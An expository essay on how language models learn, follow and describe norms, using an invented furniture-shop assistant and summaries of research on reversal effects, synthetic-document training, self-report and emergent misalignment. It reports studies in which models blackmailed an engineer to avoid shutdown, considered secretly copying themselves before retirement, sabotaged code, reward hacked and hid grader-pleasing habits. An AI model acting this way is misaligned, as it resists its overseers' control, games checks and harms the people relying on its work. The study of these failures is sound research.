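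- **Interference.** A small transformer can develop a general method for modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and still give wrong answers, because sums it memorised earlier get in the way.

Each of these suggests a test for the shop. The table shows the expected results if the assistant rarely checks the stock when it handles emails. The control is a copy of the model from before it learned the rule.

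| Test | Absent | Present but unreached | Reached but outweighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat like those in training | Same as the control | Checks | Checks |
| Choosing which of two logs follows the rule | Same as the control | Better than the control | Better than the control |
| Reasoning before handling the emails | Same as the control | Checks more often | May mention the rule and still skip the check |
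| The rule stated in the prompt | Checks | Checks | May still skip the check |
| No deadline | Little change | Little change | Checks more often |

The control is necessary because checking the stock is common sense, so a capable model could pick the right log, or work out that it should check, without having learned anything from the shop. An arbitrary detail in the rule, such as which of two warehouses to check first, would make lucky guesses rarer. The shop should also count the commands in the order system's log rather than rely on the assistant's account of what it did.

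Recognition is a weak test for the same reason that multiple choice was a weak test of reversed facts. The log that includes the stock check already contains the action that the assistant failed to produce. A model may also be able to raise many more moral considerations than one request brings out. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of philosophers' points when they wrote marking criteria for a dilemma, but scored only 68 to 72 per cent when they wrote an open-ended analysis. Even when a model produces a consideration on request, it may not act on it.

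Stating the rule in the prompt can't show whether a model never learned a norm or learned it but failed to recall it, because a good assistant will follow an instruction it has never seen before. Stating the rule may also lead the model to follow a norm that it had recalled but that other considerations had outweighed.

A better test would use a reminder that doesn't contain the rule. Jang and colleagues restored their model's recall with an internal state taken from a prompt about a different country, so that state could not have supplied the right capital. The shop could similarly start the email task with a short exchange about opening hours, written in the style of the training chats.

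Suppose the assistant checks the stock in 96 of 100 chats but only 8 of 100 email tasks, while the control checks in 10 chats and 7 email tasks. If, after the exchange about opening hours, the assistant checks in 71 email tasks and the control in 8, then the rule was already in the assistant's weights but the email task alone didn't activate it. If instead the exchange has no effect, but removing the deadline raises the assistant's figure to 80 and leaves the control's at 7, then the deadline was outweighing the rule.

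Perhaps neither change would help. The assistant would then have a habit of checking the stock only in chats, and the shop would have to teach it to do so in emails as well. The same ambiguity arose for GPT-5 and Bobby Paterson's band.

No single result here is decisive. *Agentic Large Language Models* argues that one test, passed or failed, can't settle whether a model has a capacity. For instance, a model that can't answer in the format of a psychological test may still give the right answer the higher probability.

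### Why an unreached norm can still do harm

Competence matters less for a norm than for a fact. If GPT-5 has stored a band's name but can't produce it, the stored fact is still worth having because a better question may bring it out. A norm is a disposition to act. If a customer's desk doesn't arrive on Thursday because the assistant didn't check the stock, it doesn't help the customer that the assistant would have checked in a chat.

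Some philosophers set a higher standard for moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes work by Haas and colleagues, who define it as the capacity to give acceptable answers for morally appropriate reasons. They warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that current models lack moral competence if it requires concern for others. The shop can test whether its assistant checks the stock without settling whether the assistant is morally competent.

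An unreached norm is in one respect more dangerous than an absent one. If the assistant had never learned the rule, the shop would have found the problem in the first test chats. Because the assistant passed them, the shop had a reason to trust it with the order system. The norm may also become inconsistent when the shop revises it. If the assistant has separate habits for chats and emails, new training chats that tell it to check the courier's capacity too might leave its emails following the old rule.

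How much harm follows depends on where the gaps are. In a talk in December 2025, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, discussed the fear that AI systems will end up with strange motives that merely happened to do well in training. He accepted that such systems would probably behave oddly on some unfamiliar inputs, but he said that we need a further argument to show that they would do so on the inputs that matter, and another to show that the odd behaviour would be catastrophic. Image classifiers can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus, but we can't infer from that alone how well they will classify the pictures people need them to sort.

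How much a gap in a norm matters also depends on where the gap falls. An assistant that doesn't check the stock when a customer writes in verse has a minor flaw, but the flaw is serious if it occurs whenever the assistant has access to the order system, because there its promises bind the shop.

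## From stating a norm to acting on it, and from acting to stating

The furniture shop could also teach its rule in words, by training the assistant on a staff handbook instead of sample chats. The third experiment by Berglund and colleagues is the closest direct test of whether a model acts on such text. They wrote 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web", and turned each pair into an instruction. One set put the question first ("Answer [question] with [answer]"), and the other put the answer first ("Answer with [answer] when you see [question]"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, so that a model could learn to follow the instructions. The test used the other 100 questions.

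Berglund and colleagues trained separate copies of three Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, on each set. The copies trained on question-first instructions gave the right answer more than 80 per cent of the time. For those trained on answer-first instructions, accuracy drifted between 0 and 7 per cent instead of rising as training went on. Berglund and colleagues attribute these low scores to chance. Picking one of the 1,100 answers at random would score only about 0.1 per cent, but a model can sometimes be right by giving any answer from training that suits the question, such as the title of a children's book.

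### What the instructions show about norms

Both sets of instructions require the same behavior, so the gap must come from word order. The 1,000 examples of instructions being followed didn't close the gap. The reversal curse therefore affects statements about what to do as well as statements of fact.

The 80 per cent is weaker evidence that the models followed instructions. The question comes before the answer in both the instruction and the test, so a model could succeed by continuing a familiar string of words. Instructions of the form "Never answer [question] with [answer]" would have shown whether the models used the meaning of the sentence. There is reason to doubt that they did, since *Social Priors* (2026) cites work in which models adopted claims that their training documents marked as false. This is a concern for any norm phrased as a prohibition.

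The experiment also used rules that a model can't work out. Nothing about the question makes "Charlotte's Web" the right answer, so the model needs a link from that question to that title. The shop's rule, "Check the stock before you promise a date", covers a whole class of situations in which the action makes sense, so a model that has read it could use what it already knows about shops to apply it. The failure in Experiment 3 is therefore a better guide to the arbitrary parts of a norm, such as which of two warehouses to check first.

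### Acting on a description

In *Taken out of context* (2023), the project during which two of them noticed the reversal curse, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues had already studied descriptions of behaviour that the model can carry out in many situations. They finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots. One, Pangolin, spoke German, another gave the opposite of any adjective, and a third gave a country's international calling code. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots responding. The researchers then prompted the model with a chatbot's name and an input, and checked whether it responded as described without reasoning first.

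Training on 300 copies of each description raised accuracy from 2 per cent to at most 6 per cent, and the researchers attributed the difference to errors in the automatic marking. Training on 300 paraphrases raised it to 17 per cent. Examples of other chatbots at work didn't help unless the data also included paraphrases. In the reversal experiments, by contrast, paraphrases that kept the original order didn't help models state the facts in the reverse order.

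Models were also better at recalling a description than at acting on it. Even the smallest GPT-3 model learned to state a chatbot's task in response to new prompts, but the ability to act on the description improved much more with model size. Part of the gap is a lack of skill at the tasks themselves, because small models also did worse when the description was in the prompt. When the prompt identified the chatbot only by its maker, so that the model had to combine information from two documents, the best score was 9 per cent.

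A last experiment showed that a description can influence later training. The researchers used rewards to train Llama-7B to write film reviews as Pangolin. A review earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 more for being in German, though the prompt never mentioned German. After 500 steps, a model previously trained on documents that included some about Pangolin answered in German 88 per cent of the time and averaged 9.16 points. A model trained on the same documents except those about Pangolin did not learn to answer in German and averaged 0.95 points.

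The first model then answered in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The description had helped it find the rewarded behaviour, but the behaviour no longer depended on the description. If the same happened with a norm, later correcting the documents might not correct the model's conduct.

### Documents about how an assistant behaves

Researchers have since scaled up this approach, which is now called synthetic document finetuning. They use one model to write thousands of articles, memos, stories and other texts that describe a world in which some statement is true, then train another model on them by next-token prediction. Many do this during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training.

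Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used such documents to change how a model predicts an AI will behave. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied how this text portrayed AI systems. In two versions, about 1 per cent of the text was synthetic documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either well or badly. The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one acceptable and one harmful action. They wrote documents to match 2,671 of these and none to match the rest. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model chose the harmful action before any post-training.

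| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9 | 6 |

The documents about good behaviour worked as well on situations they didn't match as on those they did, so the model had learned more than a set of answers. The effect lasted through post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in a final stage, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, worked nearly as well.

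However, the models were choosing between two written options, one of which was the acceptable action, so the test measures something closer to recognition than to conduct. Tice and colleagues chose it because their models were too small for multi-step tasks with tools. Imitation of the documents also can't fully explain the results. After post-training, the model trained on documents about AIs behaving badly did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because training a model out of a behaviour is easier when the model already represents that behaviour clearly.

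A document that shows an AI following a norm is partly a demonstration, so a model that reads it may simply copy that AI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) avoids this problem by using documents that describe which coding habits various authorities reward but not how any AI responds. If a model changes its habits after reading them, it can't simply be copying an AI it has read about.

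### Demonstrations and reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations of good conduct with demonstrations that also gave reasons. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that gave the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival's research. It took the unethical course 22 per cent of the time, averaged over three tests. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations, in which the assistant always declined the unethical course, reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.

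For another set of transcripts, they told the model writing the responses to think openly about its ethical obligations, then removed this instruction before training. The assistant again declined every time, but usually explained why. After training on these transcripts, the rate was about 3 per cent. The benefit didn't depend on having more transcripts, since a comparison with 8,000 in each set gave similar results. The new responses may also have been better in other ways, so the reasons may not be the only cause.

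If they are, one explanation is that the assistant learned to state the norm in the situation where it applies. Once it has written that falsifying a record would be deceptive, the norm is in its context, and models use information in their context much more reliably than information stored in their weights. The same reasons also recur in situations that call for very different actions, so training on one situation is more likely to help with another.

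Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants Claude to have, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably. In a test where the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same information in chat form. Those that recalled the content better also blackmailed less often, which is some evidence that they hadn't merely memorised it, though models trained on more documents would tend to do better on both measures anyway.

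The models still gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", as did Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose training used these methods. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues illustrate this kind of gap with an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model can learn what an assistant called Claude values without applying those values to its own next action, regardless of the word order in the training text.

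### When the statement survives and the conduct changes

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how firmly training on documents ties a model's behavior to a norm. The models' task is to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some models were trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a seven-clause charter based loosely on egalitarian principles, and others on documents about dispatchers who always take the cheapest crew. After 190 million tokens of these documents, GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, learned the task from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimizing cost led to the same choice.

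When the motives later conflicted, the model given documents about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and the model given documents about profit took the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Both models had the same examples, so the documents must have caused the difference. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with examples favouring the opposite motive, these figures fell to 13 and 46 per cent respectively.

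The loss shows how so few examples could do this. Let p be the probability that the model follows the charter when the motives conflict, and suppose that it makes no other mistakes. Its average loss on the mixed examples is

$$\mathcal{L}(p) = 0.98 \times 0 + 0.02 \times \left(-\log(1-p)\right)$$

At p = 0.9 the loss is about 0.046, and it keeps falling as p falls. The ambiguous examples contribute nothing at any value of p, and all the examples that bear on the choice train the model away from the charter. The documents gave the model a starting point, but by this stage nothing was training it to follow the charter.

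In chat, the model still answered questions about the clauses correctly and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. Its choices, however, had become sensitive to price. It followed the charter less as the right crew became more expensive relative to the alternative, whereas the model trained only on ambiguous examples followed the charter regardless of the price difference. The price-sensitive model still seems to retrieve the norm, but to give it less weight than the price difference when that difference is large.

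Training by reward produced a similar split. In a Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model then learned from ambiguous examples, but by only 8 when it learned the same task by reward without reasoning. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some clauses or was ignoring them.

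They also tested two clauses that appeared in the documents but not in the examples. The examples showed the model following the other five, which it learned fully with or without the documents. On the two missing from the examples, the documents raised correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-weight Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the documents described in general terms dispatchers who respected the two clauses, instead of showing dispatchers applying them. In a second setting, an invented programming language called Python 4, finetuning on some of the rules made models follow the others less often.

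Most of these results come from a single training run per condition in a simple setting, and AI companies may have better methods. Still, the results fit with other tests. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of such documents tend to disappear when a model is later trained to reason, and that the documents bring no clear improvement in more realistic tests. Anthropic's gains did survive training by reward, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it didn't conflict with the documents.

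A statement can also work when it is in the prompt but fail when the model learns it through training. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. The model then endorsed this view when asked directly, in debates and when judging its own work.

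The purpose was to prevent wider damage from later training, because models that learn to reward hack can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Models given a prompt describing reward hacking as acceptable during that training showed hardly any of this wider misbehaviour. The documents made the misbehaviour worse, with runs that used them scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where higher means more misaligned, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs with neither the documents nor the prompt.

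When documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, models took on those stances after learning to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association but have trouble overriding an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. Whether or not the documents had the intended effect, the model's own statements suggested that it had absorbed them.

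### From conduct to self-description

Models can also describe conduct they learned only by example, even when nobody has trained them to describe themselves. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues finetuned models to make risky choices and then asked how they would describe their attitude to lotteries. The models answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives another example from the same work, in which a model trained to write insecure code could say that its code was insecure.

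Later work found that very small changes to a model can produce this effect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which training could adjust only a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state. The model learned to take risks and could still report that it did. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) produced self-description with a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest adjustment this common finetuning method allows, but the effect was specific to the domain.

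A steering vector suggests how conduct could carry over to a statement without a separate reverse entry. Call the vector v, and let w_risky and w_word be the weights that turn the model's internal state into scores for the risky option and for the word "risk-seeking". Adding v changes the two scores by

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{risky}} = w_{\mathrm{risky}} \cdot v, \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{word}} = w_{\mathrm{word}} \cdot v$$

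Training adjusts v to raise the first score. The second also rises if the two sets of weights overlap along v, as they may well in a model trained on a lot of text about people who take risks and the words for them. "Uriah Hawthorne" and "Abyssal Melodies" had no such connection before training. On this simplified account, a model can name a trait it has acquired when pretraining has already linked that kind of behavior to the trait's name.

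Models can sometimes describe themselves more precisely than with a single word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly chosen weights for the options' features. The model could then report roughly how much weight it gave each feature, and training it on such reports made its reports more accurate.

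Across a wider range of behaviours, models describe their own habits poorly without help. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of copies of a model different habits, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling, always choosing the cheapest home or playing down fire risks. When asked about unusual behaviour, Qwen3 models described the right habit less than 10 per cent of the time, whether they had 0.6 billion or 14 billion weights. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could add to any copy, to make the copy describe its habit. On copies not used to train the adapter, the rate rose to 37.7 per cent for the smallest model and 77.3 per cent for the largest.

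A single adapter can't contain the answer for every copy, so each copy's own weights must have supplied information about its habit. Practice in reporting some habits also helped with reporting others, unlike the practice with inverse questions in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

The adapter also worked on some models trained to hide their behaviour. One had 52 related habits, all of which served to earn high scores from the system that graded its answers. It reported two of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but never stated the aim behind them. A model may therefore be able to list some of its habits without being able to state the norm that unites them.

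### Predicting ordinary conduct

The habits in these experiments were strong and often strange. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their ordinary conduct. They used nine existing tests and 12 model setups, including some models both with and without reasoning. One test measures, for each exam subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

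The table shows how well different sources predicted when a model would misbehave or fail more often, measured by correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
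| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured conduct | 0.53 |

A model's predictions about itself were no better than its predictions about AI agents in general, even though on some of the tests most of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to the model. Models also described themselves too favourably, predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Frontier models predicted their own behaviour no better than smaller ones did. Finetuning a model on records of its own conduct improved some narrow predictions but also changed the conduct, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before finetuning.

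*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an earlier, conflicting result in which models predicted their own behaviour better than did other models trained on records of that behaviour. The tasks differ considerably, and the disagreement is unresolved. Even so, a model can name a trait that finetuning has just exaggerated and still be an unreliable source on its everyday behaviour.

### Word order and kind of task

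The two directions seem to depend on different things. Models needed varied text to learn to act on a statement, and they did better when the training also showed someone acting on it. They could describe their own conduct without any such statements in training if the conduct was distinctive and had a familiar name. Otherwise they needed practice in reporting it. The evidence doesn't show that one direction is easier in general, because no experiment here taught the same norm both ways and compared the results.

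Word order explains the failure in Experiment 3, because it was the only thing that differed. The dispatchers' departure from the charter and the poor self-description have a different cause, the kind of task. Reciting a rule, choosing a crew and describing a habit require different outputs, and training can change one while leaving the others nearly as they were. Word order doesn't explain why the dispatchers stopped following the charter, because they had followed it 90 per cent of the time after reading the same documents. The 164 examples changed their choices without changing what they said. Word order doesn't explain the poor self-description either, since the training included no description in any order.

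An experiment could separate the two explanations by training one set of model copies on documents that always put an invented norm's situation before its action, and another set on documents that always put the action first. Researchers would then ask some copies in each set to state the norm and put the others in the situation. If word order matters for norms as it does for arbitrary answers, the copies trained on action-first documents should be much worse at following the norm than those trained on situation-first documents. If the kind of task matters more, both sets should state the norm better than they follow it.

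Something like the reversal curse may still apply to the part of a norm that a model sees only in its input. Shenoy and colleagues used their adapter on nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of them, the adapter's reports revealed at least once that the model would comply with harmful requests, but the reports never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name appeared only in users' messages, which the models never learned to produce. Coda-Forno and colleagues found the same limit with facts. A model couldn't produce the part of a fact that it had seen only as input during training.

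A user's message usually contains the situation where a norm applies, and the assistant's response contains the action. A model trained on chats might therefore be able to report what it does but not when. The adapter's training did include reports that named a condition, such as a request to fix spelling, so this limit isn't absolute. The adapter may also have missed the ciphers only because they were unlike anything in that training.

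## Norms that stay in their training setting and traits that spread beyond it

The furniture shop is an invented example, but MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar real case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code. After safety training on ordinary chat prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

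The argument about framings predicts a gap like this. But besides lacking safety training for agentic tasks, the model had already learned bad habits from reward in coding, so the chat training had to overcome those habits as well as carry over to a new setting. This differs from reversing a fact about an invented composer, where the model has no earlier habit to overcome.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The third stopped the wider misbehaviour even though the model still cheated. The success of varied safety training doesn't settle what caused the gap, because adding the missing situations would help under almost any explanation, just as adding reversed sentences helps with facts.

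### What a questionnaire can show

If safety training can affect only how a model behaves in chat, safety tests may likewise measure only that behavior. Many tests describe a situation in a few lines and ask a model what it would do. One tells the model that it is a babysitter and has it choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are poor evidence about an agent built on the same model. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, the software that feeds it information and carries out its commands. A researcher who infers the agent's behavior from the questionnaire has to assume that the bare model's answers predict what the model will do in its scaffold, and that its behavior in a few situations predicts its behavior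 in the rest.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly criticize the assumption about scaffolds. The agent's inputs are longer and messier than a questionnaire's, and its outputs are actions rather than choices between listed options. It also acts over many steps in an environment that responds to its actions, and its scaffold shapes how it reasons and plans.

A model that a company is about to retire illustrates the difference. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that it will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it will. The agent gets the same news in a cheerful email, among others about lunch plans, gossip about a rival laboratory and a fire safety policy, and nobody mentions copying. To misbehave, the agent would have to notice that the email concerns it, think of making a copy, and find a way to do so.

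The questionnaire therefore tests something like recognition, because it supplies the action and the model only has to judge it. The results could be wrong in either direction. When acting as an agent, a model that rejects an option on paper might never think of that option, or it might do something equally bad without treating it as a moral choice.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also doubt that models can accurately report what they would do in a hypothetical case. Blandfort and Pawar's results support this doubt, since models given only a description of a situation predicted their own behavior hardly better than chance. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young extend the criticism to alignment training, which they think relies on a similar step from responses to behavior. They concede that their theoretical reasons and empirical evidence are preliminary, and that whether answers carry over to agents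 is an open empirical question.

In the dispatcher experiments by Baines and colleagues, charter-following fell from 90 to 13 per cent, while the model's stated preference for rules in chat hardly changed. A questionnaire would have missed nearly all of the change in behaviour. However, the researchers had built the setting to put the two motives in conflict, so the size of the gap between behaviour and stated preference is weak evidence about deployed models.

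Evidence from deployed models is less one-sided. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents in high-stakes test scenarios. These cases show that current safety training doesn't prevent misconduct by agents, but without matching chat questions they can't show a gap between models' answers and their actions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests helped to rank the models even though they didn't accurately predict how often each would respect warnings. Because the tests used simulated work environments, this result supports realistic tests more than questionnaires.

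### Why safe conduct may be harder to generalise

Safe conduct could fail to carry over because developers train for it badly, or because it is harder to generalise than the task itself. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that the second cause explains at least part of the failure.

Suppose a drone has to fly to a target. If the target moves by a metre, the direct route moves by a metre at most. But if a forbidden block is in the way, the same small move may switch the best safe route to the other side of the block. A drone that has practised with a few targets can infer the direct routes to targets in between, but it has much less information for guessing where the safe route switches sides.

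The usual measure of this sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output of a function and the change in its input. For a function K that turns a task Q into a way of acting, it is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K) = \sup_{Q_1 \neq Q_2} \frac{\lVert K(Q_1) - K(Q_2)\rVert}{\lVert Q_1 - Q_2\rVert}$$

Slutzky and colleagues analyse a simple system from control theory. It has a state x, the agent chooses an action u, and a disturbance w pushes the state around:

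$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Dw_t, \qquad \text{reward}_t = -x_t^{\top}Qx_t - u_t^{\top}Ru_t$$

The matrix Q defines the task by setting the penalty for each kind of deviation, and R sets the penalty for acting. An ordinary controller maximises the average reward under random disturbances, while a safe controller maximises the reward under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. In both cases the best action is the state multiplied by a matrix that depends on Q, called K_unsafe(Q) for the ordinary controller and K_safe(Q) for the safe one.

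Let a, b and r be the sizes of A, B and R⁻¹, measured by how much each can stretch a vector. The proof has three steps:

1. The ordinary controller can't be very sensitive to the task. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 2abr(1 + 2b²r), provided that a is small enough.
2. If A, B, D and R all act along the same axes, the safe problem splits into one-dimensional problems with exact solutions. The slope of one of these solutions gives a minimum for the safe controller's sensitivity.
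3. Dividing the minimum by the maximum gives

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\mathrm{safe}}) \;\geq\; \frac{\alpha^3}{a\,(2+4b^2r)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\mathrm{unsafe}})$$

α lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when the extreme values of A, B and R fall on the same axis. When α, b and r are all 1 and a is 0.01, the safe controller is more than 16 times as sensitive to the task as the ordinary one. When a is 0.2, the factor is 0.83, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe controller is more sensitive. In simulations, the safe controller was always more sensitive, even when the researchers dropped the theorem's conditions.

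The theory assumes that the agent copies its teacher perfectly on every practised task, so more training on those tasks wouldn't help. The theorem doesn't prove that higher sensitivity makes generalisation worse. For that claim, Slutzky and colleagues rely on earlier work and on experiments in which an agent learned to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety.

In one experiment, a small neural network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter to different targets. The safe teachers either avoided forbidden regions or allowed for the worst gusts of force. In another, a Llama model with 1 billion weights learned to handle records in customer management software by imitating GPT-5.2. With safety requirements in its prompt, GPT-5.2 took precautions such as notifying the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. The table gives the average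 distance between the student's actions and the teacher's. The units differ between settings, so numbers are comparable only within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Practised tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018.1 |
| Linear system | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden regions | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194.2 |
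| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| Customer software | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer software | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The students copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on practised tasks, but found the safe teacher much harder to copy on new ones. The language model's error rose by 9.5 with the safe teacher and by 1.2 with the other.

These numbers measure failures of imitation, and a student can depart from its teacher without doing anything unsafe. The customer software comparison is also a little unfair to the student. GPT-5.2 could read the safety requirements, but the student's prompt contained only the task, the browser pages and its own earlier commands, so it had to infer the requirements from examples. A larger model might infer them better.

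Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough. They suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety that make the relation between them simpler. They acknowledge that they studied only imitation, which leaves open whether training by reward would do better.

### Safety learned by reward

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with rewards and found that safety partly carried over to other tasks. In the tasks the model worked on, breaking a stated rule earned more reward than following it could. One task was to complete computing jobs using an external service. The instructions capped the number of requests, but the software allowed more, and extra requests would get more work done.

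One copy of the model learned from the task reward alone. Another lost a point whenever its record contained a violation, even one that it later put right. If V_s is the value of the best run that breaks a rule and V_c the value of the best run that keeps them all, a penalty λ makes obedience the best policy when

$$\lambda > V_s - V_c$$

If the best violation is worth 0.9 and the best compliant run 0.6, for example, any penalty above 0.3 is enough.

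On the capped requests, the original model completed the task without a violation in 72.9 per cent of attempts. Training on task reward alone lowered this to 25 per cent, and training with the penalty raised it to 91.7 per cent. When the instructions allowed more requests, the model trained with the penalty used the extra allowance without a violation in 93.8 per cent of attempts, so it hadn't just learned to make few requests.

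Shen then tested whether this carried over to other kinds of work. Shen trained two copies of the model, one with the penalty and one without, only on repairing software and publishing valid evidence that it worked. Both then had to allocate limited resources. The copy trained without the penalty broke a rule for profit in 28 of 62 runs (45.2 per cent), and the copy trained with it did so in 17 of 62 (27.4 per cent). When the rules allowed more resources, the copy trained with the penalty also did more useful work.

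The gain was larger in the other direction. Models that had practised on resource tasks had to release a product whose owner changed the rules about evidence and approval midway. Safe completion was 53.1 per cent without the penalty and 89.1 per cent with it. In a version that added changing permissions for an outside vendor, the gain was only 10.9 percentage points.

These comparisons may overstate how far safety spreads, because the copy without the penalty had learned to take shortcuts, and shortcuts can spread too. One copy trained only on resource tasks left the forbidden answers in its input data when given a prediction task from another benchmark. Part of the difference between 45.2 and 27.4 per cent may therefore come from shortcuts spreading in one copy rather than safety spreading in the other.

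Shen's results don't contradict those of Slutzky and colleagues, whose experiments showed only that safe conduct is harder to generalise. It probably also matters that Shen's instructions always stated the rules, while the student in the customer software had no such text to follow. With the rules stated, a model could do well on a new task by learning the general habit of staying within what the instructions permit.

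The rules were in the prompt, so a failure to recall them can't explain why the copies trained on task reward broke them. These models had learned from reward to prefer the extra work, and they needed few examples to learn it. When only a quarter of the training tasks contained conflicts, profitable violations on the capped requests still reached 97.9 per cent after 128 updates.

### Narrow training with broad effects

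Other traits spread so widely that the problem is containing them. In 2025 Betley, Evans and colleagues finetuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Traits other than malice can spread in the same way. A model trained to give the 19th-century names of birds also began to express 19th-century opinions about women.

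A likely explanation is that the model already represents the kinds of people who write certain kinds of text. Training can make insecure code more probable by strengthening the model's representation of a malicious or careless author, which also affects its advice about medicines. OpenAI researchers found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which identified internal features that corresponded to misaligned characters. One feature, linked to toxic characters, had an especially strong influence on whether a model misbehaved. The mechanism resembles the steering vector that made a model both take risks and call itself risk-seeking.

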